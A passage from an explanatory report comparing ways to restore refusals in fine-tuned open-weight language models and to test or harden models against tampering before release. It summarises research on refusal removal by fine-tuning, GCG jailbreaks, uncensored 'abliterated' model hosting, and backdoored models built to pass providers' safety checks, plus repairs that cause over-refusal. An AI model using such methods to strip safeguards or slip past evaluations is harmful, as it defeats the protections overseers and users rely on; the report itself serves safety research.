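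Now suppose the counterpart is at (1.4, 0.5), because whatever made it answer harmful requests also made it better at answering medical ones. The safety vector becomes (−0.4, 1.5), and the same repair gives

(1.8, 1.1) + 0.5 · (−0.4, 1.5) = (1.6, 1.85)

Refusals recover as before, but the model loses a quarter of its task gain. Raising the strength to 1 gives (1.4, 2.6). The model then loses half of its task gain, and its refusal weight rises well above the parent's, so it might start refusing harmless requests.

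The damage to real models can be much worse. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions by topic, with some harmful examples mixed into the data. RESTA then cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 25% and raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only from 4% to 33%. On Qwen2.5-7B, RESTA lowered accuracy from 68% to 63% and raised refusals from 20% to 94%.

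In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between tasks. RESTA reduced a coding model's share of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0%, but raised a medical model's share from 8.3% to 23.3%. Both groups were comparing RESTA with their own methods, so they had little reason to look for its best settings.

The strength matters a great deal. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. When they added a safety vector at full strength, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and answered 20.7% of medical exam questions correctly. The exam has four options per question, so guessing would have scored about 25%. Adding more of the safety vector had made the model less safe, probably because so large a step took the weights out of the region where the model works at all. After the researchers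 had chosen a setting for each method, the results were much better:

| Version | HarmBench requests refused | AdvBench requests refused | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA variant, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

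None of the three brought refusals back to the parent's level. The RESTA variant even lowered them on AdvBench.

Vector addition also seems to work best when training has done little damage to a model's refusals. Mathematics training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate only slightly, from 80.3% to 77.5%, and adding a safety vector then raised it to 96.7%. Code training lowered the smaller Llama's rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. The vector raised that rate to 68.0%, while a method that trains the model against harmful answers reached 99.1%. Seth and colleagues ran each test only once. Because 96.7% is well above the parent model's rate, the repaired model should also be tested for over-refusal.

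### Limiting the change

Several methods try to keep the safety part of a repair and leave out whatever would damage the task. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, corrects the fine-tuning update itself. For each layer it compares the update, ΔW, with the directions in which aligned and unaligned weights differ. If too little of the update lies in those directions, the method replaces it with its projection:

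ΔW → CΔW

The matrix C keeps the part of the update that lies within this safety subspace and removes most of the rest. The reasoning is that changes similar to those made by alignment are less likely to break it. However, the projection restricts the directions of a change without reversing it, so an update that lies entirely within the subspace could still weaken refusals.

Seth and colleagues found that applying Safe LoRA to the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on mathematics increased refusals and also raised mathematics scores by about 9 points compared with the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have reduced the model's mathematical ability, as it did in most of Goel and colleagues' experiments, and discarding part of the update may have restored some of it.

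SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues (2025), uses a similar comparison to find the layers that have drifted. It blends only those with the matching layers of a safety-trained model:

W_repaired = a · W_modified + (1 − a) · W_safe

Layers that pass the comparison keep their fine-tuned weights. This method gave the best overall result in the medical test, and the score on medical questions rose slightly. But *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied SafeMERGE to five models for medicine, law and finance and found that refusals of ordinary harmless instructions rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. The medical test would not have revealed this side effect because it counted only refusals of harmful requests and correct exam answers.

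LSSF selects directions within each layer. Starting from a safety vector δ, it computes

W_repaired = W_modified + αPδ

P keeps only the output directions that an aligned model uses most when it refuses harmful requests. In the two-weight example, P would turn the vector (−0.4, 1.5) into (0, 1.5), with no loss in task performance. LSSF keeps more directions in some layers than in others, depending on how widely safety-related activity is spread. After LSSF, the topic-sorting Llama that RESTA had badly damaged had an accuracy of 64% and refused at least 99% of the requests in three sets of harmful requests.

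A second experiment gives more direct evidence that a safety vector contains parts that aren't necessary for refusals. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist requests written to get past its safeguards. Its refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its instruction-following score fell from 82% to 35%. When they added only the selected part of that weight change to the original model, refusals still rose to 98% and the instruction-following score stayed at 82%. However, the main comparisons don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, a test that matters most for models that refuse almost everything harmful.

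Researchers disagree about how far this separation can go. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), cited by Seth and colleagues, found that safety updates and capability updates are not linearly separable. If the two overlap, no projection can remove all of the harm to the task without also removing some of the safety. LSSF's results suggest that the overlap is small enough to ignore for sorting questions by topic, but they are weaker evidence about a skill such as medical advice, which draws on some of the same judgements as refusing.

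EnchTable tries to produce a cleaner vector from the start. It trains a model under a constraint that makes the model's outputs change in direct proportion to its weights, which tends to keep different skills in different weights. It does this training once for each family of models and does not train the models it repairs. EnchTable then scales the vector twice, coarsely and finely, to limit interference with the task.

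Wu and colleagues report that on medical questions EnchTable left 0.2% of answers unsafe and scored 73.8% on usefulness, while the best earlier method left 4.8% unsafe and scored 56.9%. On code, EnchTable left 4.6% unsafe, more than RESTA's 2.0%. Its advantage therefore seems to be working acceptably well across tasks. Users need the model from before fine-tuning and an aligned model with the same architecture, but not the fine-tuning data.

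### Strengthening the signal to refuse

A fine-tuned model may still react to a harmful request in the way its parent did, only more weakly. The adapter described in *Safety Direction Adapter* amplifies that reaction. If h is the list of numbers that part of a layer produces, and v is the refusal direction with a length of 1, the patched weights produce

h + λ(v · h)v

The product v · h is the strength of the signal along the refusal direction. If v · h is 2 and λ is 0.2, the patch raises it to 2.4. The parts of h at right angles to v stay the same. Because the patch multiplies the signal, it has no effect on a model that no longer produces one.

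Han and Takahashi calculate the patch once from a family's official model, which takes a minute or two, and store it as a small add-on similar to a LoRA. A company can then attach the patch unchanged to any fine-tuned model from that family.

SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, adds a filter:

h + α(r · Πh)r

Here r is the parent's refusal direction, and Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of the model's response to harmful requests. Π should leave little of h for a harmless request, so the patch should barely affect the answer. The patch has no separate classifier or cut-off, and the size of its effect depends only on the model's own activity.

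The method worked better with the parent's refusal direction than with the fine-tuned model's own. Chhabra and colleagues tested a version without the filter on a medical Llama 2 model, using GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that defeats a model's refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4% with the parent's direction, but only to 25% with the fine-tuned model's. The filter also responded much more to harmful requests than to harmless ones when it used the parent's direction, but only slightly more when it used the fine-tuned model's.

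With the filter in place, they tested five publicly available models:

| Model | Success of GCG attack | Compliance with harmful requests in its own field | Change in refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
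| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

All three Llama models already refused every direct request in a general test, so they improved in resisting attacks and in refusals within their own fields. The legal and financial Llamas remained fairly easy to attack. The financial Gemma improved most but also had the largest loss, 5 points on a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

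The excellent figures for harmless instructions come from an easy test. Few of its 1,000 Alpaca instructions sound dangerous, so it could miss a rise in refusals of borderline requests. In longer conversations, some abilities improved and others declined, with no clear pattern. The financial Gemma's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical Gemma's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues also adjusted the settings for each model, so a company would have to do some testing on a new model before expecting similar results.

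### What the adapter did to public models

Han and Takahashi tried their adapter on the same publicly shared models that they had audited. A higher over-refusal score again means that a model accepts more harmless requests. The table shows the average change in points when they attached the adapter:

| Family | Safety | Hacking | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
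| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Before the adapter was added, the eight small Llamas averaged 4.2 points below the official model across the four measures, so the adapter closed a little over half of the gap. Their safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8. Their general ability, by far the largest part of the gap, did not improve. Three of the eight probably never had Meta's safety training, so some of the gain may come from giving those models safety behaviour for the first time.

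The average also doesn't show that three small Llamas got worse, with overall scores falling by 1.1 to 2.0 points. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, had been safer than the official model before the repair. When Han and Takahashi changed the harmless examples used to help define the refusal direction, its score rose by 0.5 points instead. This suggests that some side effects are avoidable, but also that a company can't assume one adapter will suit every model in a family.

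In the audit, the small Qwen models were as safe as the official model but refused far too many harmless requests. Instead of correcting this, the adapter made them safer still and lowered the share of harmless requests they accepted from 26.3% to 24.4%.

This was one of the mildest of six versions. The version closest to the standard method in the research literature raised the Qwen models' safety score by 12.2 points and their hacking score by 26.8, but lowered their over-refusal score by 21.8 and their general ability score by 12.8. The models then accepted only 4.6% of harmless requests. Their average over the four measures still rose by 1.1 points, so judged by the average alone, this would have looked like a successful repair. The mild version caused larger losses in the 27-billion-weight Qwen models than in the small ones, and the larger models' average fell slightly.

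### Three repairs under the same tests

Han and Takahashi also compared their adapter with RESTA and SafetyLock on the eight small Llamas. SafetyLock, by Zhu and colleagues (2024), doesn't change the weights. It pushes the model's internal activity in a safe direction while the model writes. Its own paper reports that it reduced harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data. On the public models the picture was quite different:

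| Repair | Safety | Hacking | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock made the models refuse many more harmless requests and left them with a general ability score of 1.1 out of 100. RESTA and the adapter tied on the average score. The adapter improved safety more, but only RESTA reduced over-refusal.

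RESTA's mild side effects here are hard to reconcile with the collapse that Zhou and colleagues observed in their topic-sorting Llama. The models and strengths differed, and the small Llamas had little ability to lose, since their average general score was only 7.3 before any repair.

The adapter also had an advantage over the other methods because it was built from prompts very similar to the test prompts. Han and Takahashi derived its direction from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested it on the rest, while RESTA and SafetyLock used data released by their own developers. The adapter's lead on safety might shrink on harmful requests of a different kind.

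The scoring is another reason for caution, because the three automatic judges often disagreed. When Han and Takahashi scored the same answers with one judge at a time, the adapter's effect on safety sometimes changed from a gain to a loss. In one case, the answers before and after the repair both began by calling the malware theoretically possible, but they received different labels. The 2.6-point gap between the adapter and RESTA is too small to show which is safer. The finding that SafetyLock worsened over-refusal by 13.8 points is more believable, although it depends on the same judges.

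### Refusals or judgement

Preference training can teach a model when to refuse, what to offer instead, and how to handle a request that is only partly objectionable. Most tests of these patches count refusals on a fixed set of harmful prompts, so a good result shows that refusals have returned but provides little evidence about the other two behaviors.

A case from Seth and colleagues shows how the two can come apart. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, then tested it on general harmful requests and on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending:

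| Version | Harmful requests refused | Lending answers that relied on traits such as sex or religion |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 91.5% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Patched | 93.5% | 91.7% |

On the general test, the patch restored more safety than fine-tuning had removed, but on the lending test it recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The lending percentages are all consistent with a test of 24 prompts, so that recovery may amount to a single changed answer. Steering the model's activations while it generated text lowered the lending figure to 83.3%, still worse than the parent model. The parent did poorly on the lending test, so fully restoring its behaviour would not have made the product safe to use.

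The way these patches work gives another reason to doubt that they restore judgement. Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the medical Llama had lost about a quarter of its strength, and that almost all of the loss came from layers before the one they patched. The patch compensated for the weaker signal, but the earlier layers still processed requests as fine-tuning had left them. The fine-tuned model also separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly than its parent did, and strengthening the signal doesn't improve that separation.

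A safety vector could in principle restore more, since it draws on differences throughout the weights. Its effect depends on which two models it is computed from. If they differ mainly in whether they answer harmful requests, the vector will mostly make a model more willing to refuse. Seth and colleagues instead took their vector from a model with extra preference training. That vector might carry over some of the model's finer distinctions, but the refusal rates they report can't show whether it did.

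Like training on refusals, these patches are unlikely to cure emergent misalignment, because innocent questions give the patch nothing to react to.

Several other things remain untested. Han and Takahashi used fixed prompts and did not try attacks that adapt to the patched model. They also kept the audit's system prompt, which tells the model to refuse unsafe requests, so the adapter's effect without that instruction is unknown. Chhabra and colleagues tested automated attacks, but expect a determined attacker could find ways around SPECTRA. Seth and colleagues did not test long conversations or images, and they leave open whether a repair survives another round of fine-tuning. They damaged all their test models themselves, so their results may not apply to a model with an unknown history.

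### Removing a patch

Anyone who holds the weights can undo these repairs. The Safety Direction Adapter is removable by design, which helps a company withdraw a faulty patch but also lets anyone who downloads the model leave it off. SafetyLock has to run alongside the model, so anyone can omit it by running the weights alone. A developer can build a patch into the published weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken the patched model's refusals just as it weakened the parent model's.

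Publishing the patches is also risky, because the information that strengthens refusals can help someone weaken them. Han and Takahashi plan to release their adapters in stages, with a review for misuse. SafeTune's licence forbids using it to degrade the safety of deployed models, but a malicious user can ignore the licence.

A company that serves the model from its own computers avoids most of this, because its customers never receive the weights. Even then, Han and Takahashi advise testing the model both with and without the adapter before attaching it to a high-risk product.

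## What the original developer can test and protect before release

A developer that keeps its weights private can still correct a mistake after release. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the model's weights are public. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. Before publishing weights, a developer can test what other people could turn the model into and try to build in safeguards that survive modification.

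### What a test of modified copies can bound

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated misuse by counting how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) shows that this can be very misleading. On a set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI researchers fine-tuned it, it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. OpenAI therefore argues in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly change the model.

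No developer can test every possible change. If C(m) is the dangerous capability of a modified version m, then

highest C(m) among the versions tested ≤ highest C(m) among all possible versions

The test shows that the model can be made at least as dangerous as the tester made it. Someone else might make it more dangerous with other methods, so a reassuring result is stronger evidence when the tester has more skill, data and money than a likely attacker.

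### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more capable an attacker could make it after release. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. One round of training removed nearly all refusals without reducing general ability. In further rounds, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

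For comparison they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High risk level. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. The internal tests gave these results:

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
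| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all of them |

Four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, were a little less reassuring. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

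Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. The gain on professional-level security puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Fine-tuning had no refusals to remove because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up on a promising approach too early.

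Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers acknowledge an obvious flaw in their comparison. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. This would exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, which makes their finding of a small lead more credible. A more serious concern is that they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

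Comparing each release only with the last can also miss cumulative increases in capability. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best one available, each contribution is small, but together they raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

Casper and colleagues object more broadly that researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning and neglected other kinds of modification, and that nobody yet knows which combinations of changes a tester can safely skip. OpenAI's study has the same limitation. A fixed set of weights can also become more dangerous later, as better training methods and data appear.

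### Who else has run such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the reports on ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the gpt-oss report described adversarially fine-tuning the model before release. Six reports mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have taken precautions that they didn't report, but outsiders can't check those.

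At least one developer has since followed OpenAI's example. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment of Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights released in July 2026, and its smaller sibling. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. OpenAI's study did not consider such factors and measured added risk only by test scores.

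These cases remain unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. One approach simulates tampering during training and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated tampering fails. In general form, it minimises

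L_general(θ) + λ · average over attacks a of L_safety(a(θ))

Here θ represents the model's weights, a(θ) represents the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets the balance between ordinary ability and safety after tampering. The average covers only attacks that the developer thought to simulate. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity and it can't produce a useful answer.

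Papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. Each paper also tends to use its own attacks and measures, which makes the claims hard to compare.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. These included further training on harmless data, several forms of training on harmful data, and interference with the model's internal activity while it runs. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that passed a limit on lost ability:

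worst case = highest H(a, c), provided that U(a, c) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

H is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether answers comply and how specific and convincing they are. The attack is a, and its settings are c. U₀ and U are the model's scores before and after tampering on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without a limit on how far U can fall below U₀, an attack can make a model look dangerous while badly damaging its general abilities. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. With the limit, it could fall no lower than about 53%.

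Worst-case harmfulness still exceeded 0.74 for every model. Tampering does not fully explain some of these scores, because some of the 21 were base models without the usual safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering. The defended Llamas are more informative. Four of the five defences made little difference to worst-case harmfulness, while the fifth, TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered it from 0.88 to about 0.76.

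TAR's improvement came with a large drop in general performance. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 0.1. Answers in the wrong format accounted for about 8 points of the loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. A less capable model also tends to give less specific and convincing harmful answers, so some of the 0.12 may reflect lost ability rather than better protection.

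Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and again found none that withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that larger models are no more resistant. Under one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

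Defences did better against milder tampering. One weaker attack used a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster, a defence the researchers had tuned against this attack, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered a Llama base model's score only to 0.41. After training on harmless data, a Llama model's average harmfulness was 0.26 with another defence, compared with 0.35 without it, but that defence hardly affected the results of malicious training. Resistance training may therefore be more useful against a careless customer than against a determined attacker. It would still be worth having for a developer whose weights mostly go to ordinary businesses, provided it doesn't ruin the model.

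### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tamper-resistant training is usually meant to suppress something the model has already learned. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

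Their filter first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed this quick check. The strictest version removed all the others. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, sent those documents to a small classifier trained to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

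The researchers tested the filtered models with questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, and their general abilities showed no decline. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. In the 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on unrelated, harmless text. This did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

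Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and also roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Halving is far weaker than removal, because if a fact appears in 100 documents, the model can still learn it from 50. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it, and note that model cards often don't report how much data a filter removed.

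Even thorough filtering mainly makes the knowledge harder to restore. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection depends largely on how hard the missing data is to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone without expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and undid its data-filtering safeguard in a weekend. This weakens the assumption that only a skilled attacker could make such a change. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that dangerous knowledge can persist in a biological model despite filtering, and that someone may be able to extract it by probing the model's internal activity.

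A language model can also use information it did not learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could answer from it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the information. A model that lacks this knowledge may still be worse at finding and judging sources than one that has it, as a layperson is compared with an expert, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

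Filtering protects much less against bad conduct than against the misuse of specialist knowledge. A model can't give detailed instructions for a process it knows nothing about, however willing it is to comply. But insulting a customer, encouraging an eating disorder or turning down a loan because of the applicant's religion takes only ordinary language and everyday facts, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless. Whether a model does these things depends on its tendencies, which a little further training can change. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole fields of science can produce durable safeguards, while filtering for tendencies such as toxicity or refusal does not. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

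### Changes that nobody planned for

A worst-case test covers ordinary modifications only for the harm the developer measured, where they should do less damage than a deliberate attack. OpenAI's study gives some idea of how much a fine-tuned gpt-oss could help with a biological weapon, but it does not estimate how a copy fine-tuned for a bank would treat loan applicants.

Worst-case harmfulness is also a poor predictor of typical harmfulness. TamperBench shows that someone can make any of the 21 models comply with harmful requests, but this is little help in predicting how a model would behave after a clinic fine-tuned it on the clinic's own letters. Even the benchmark's tests of training on harmless data used the settings that produced the most harmful model.

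A developer that releases a model in stages can first offer fine-tuning on its own servers, see which languages, tasks and kinds of data its customers choose, and test the resulting models before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines Lab lists hosted fine-tuning among the possible stages of a release. But early customers may differ from later ones. The developer may also be unable to recognise its own model after publication, since Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization can all make current watermarks in a model's output undetectable.

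Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) leaves the remaining testing to the people who adapt the model, telling them to evaluate safety and fairness for their own use, language and population before deployment. It also advises against using Inkling for medical or legal decisions without additional fine-tuning, validation in that field and human oversight. A hospital that fine-tunes the model as advised will be using weights that Thinking Machines Lab never tested.

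## Modified models in consumer products

When a hospital fine-tunes a model and puts it into an app, patients rarely know whose model it is, whether anyone changed its weights, or whether the safety tests came before or after the change. The app's safety depends partly on what the model still refuses to do and partly on the protections around the model, which vary with how it reached the public.

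### Four routes to the public

Many organisations download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and run it behind their own app. They include public bodies such as hospitals, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, lists cost, flexibility and control over company data among the attractions for businesses. Organisations that run a modified model this way have only the refusals that remain in its weights after fine-tuning, and must build every other protection themselves.

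A company can also customise a model without holding its weights. It uploads examples to a provider such as OpenAI or Microsoft, which trains a copy and runs it on its own computers. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee reported that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through the company. The provider's filters, account controls and usage policy still apply to these models.

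When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no company stands between them and the model. An NPR report carried by WXXI News notes that these models can run without an internet connection and that their developers cannot monitor what people ask them. If the user picks a copy that someone has modified to remove its refusals, the model itself also provides little protection. A pilot test described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails under test* found almost no guardrails on such copies.

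Abliteration.ai sells access to models of this kind. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, customers can query modified open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser or from their own software. They don't need suitable hardware or the skill to choose and run a model.

Abliteration.ai runs the servers, so it could filter and monitor conversations as other hosts do. It offers a moderation layer that customers can configure and says it is working on preventing violence, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks. In January 2026, the company promised on its sales page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, to keep no inputs or outputs. That protects customers' privacy, but if the promise still holds, the company can't review a conversation after someone reports harm.

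| Route | Protections that remain | What the deployer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| App on a self-hosted fine-tuned model | Refusals that survive in the weights | System prompt, filters, age checks, monitoring, usage rules and a way to withdraw the model |
| Customised model behind a provider's interface | Surviving refusals, the provider's check before use, its filters, account controls and usage policy | System prompt, age checks, tests for the product's own purpose and a plan for crisis messages |
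| Local download | Refusals that survive in the weights | Usually there is no deployer, so users would have to add any protection themselves |
| Hosted unrestricted model | Whatever the host enforces, with optional moderation | Nearly everything, if a business builds a consumer product on it |

### What providers check before a customised model goes into use

Stanford HAI warned in January 2024 that fine-tuning by customers fundamentally conflicts with models' safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft both automatically test fine-tuned models and block those that fail.

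The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the training job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and measures harmful output in the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, so a customer whose model passes may not learn how close it came to failing.

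OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including threats, hate, illegal acts, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI blocks a model if too many test examples fail in any one category. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their purpose.

Customers need those evaluations because neither list includes the accuracy of medical advice, emotional dependence or the safe use of tools. OpenAI's "advice" category comes closest, but it covers only advice that violates OpenAI's policies. The subtly wrong medical answers in Kaplan's training data might have passed a scan for violence, sex, hate and self-harm. Neither list includes over-refusal, so a model that refused to help half its users could also pass.

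A dishonest customer can try to build a model that passes the tests. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker can use innocent-looking data to produce a model that seems harmless until it receives a trigger only the attacker knows. Most businesses have no reason to plant a trigger, so the missing categories are probably the bigger problem for ordinary consumer products.

The checks can also be inconsistent. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model failed after training with the same data and settings as an earlier model that had passed. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. This is a single complaint, but it shows that a change in the test can alter the verdict even if the customer's method stays the same.

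Once a model is in use, Microsoft's standard filters screen both the user's messages and the model's replies. They rate content as safe, low, medium or high in the same four categories, with medium as the default threshold. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* gives an example of a message rated low, in which someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide asks for advice. The filter rightly lets it through, so that person's safety depends on how the fine-tuned model replies.

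The low level also includes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss, so the default filter would allow them. Some messages about wanting to die fall into the medium level, and the filter may block these and send the app an error. The deployer then has to decide what a person in crisis sees. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others. Customers can also change the filter settings.

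Microsoft also offers a tool for testing the complete product. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, one model based on GPT-4o attacks the customer's application and another labels the results. The tool tests for harmful content and weaknesses to jailbreaks, so the customer would still need separate tests for wrong doses or unwanted bookings.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them. Companies that rely on those versions will have to switch to another model and repeat their tests on it. Some will probably choose open-weight models, and will then also have to replace the provider's checks and filters.

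### Harm in conversations

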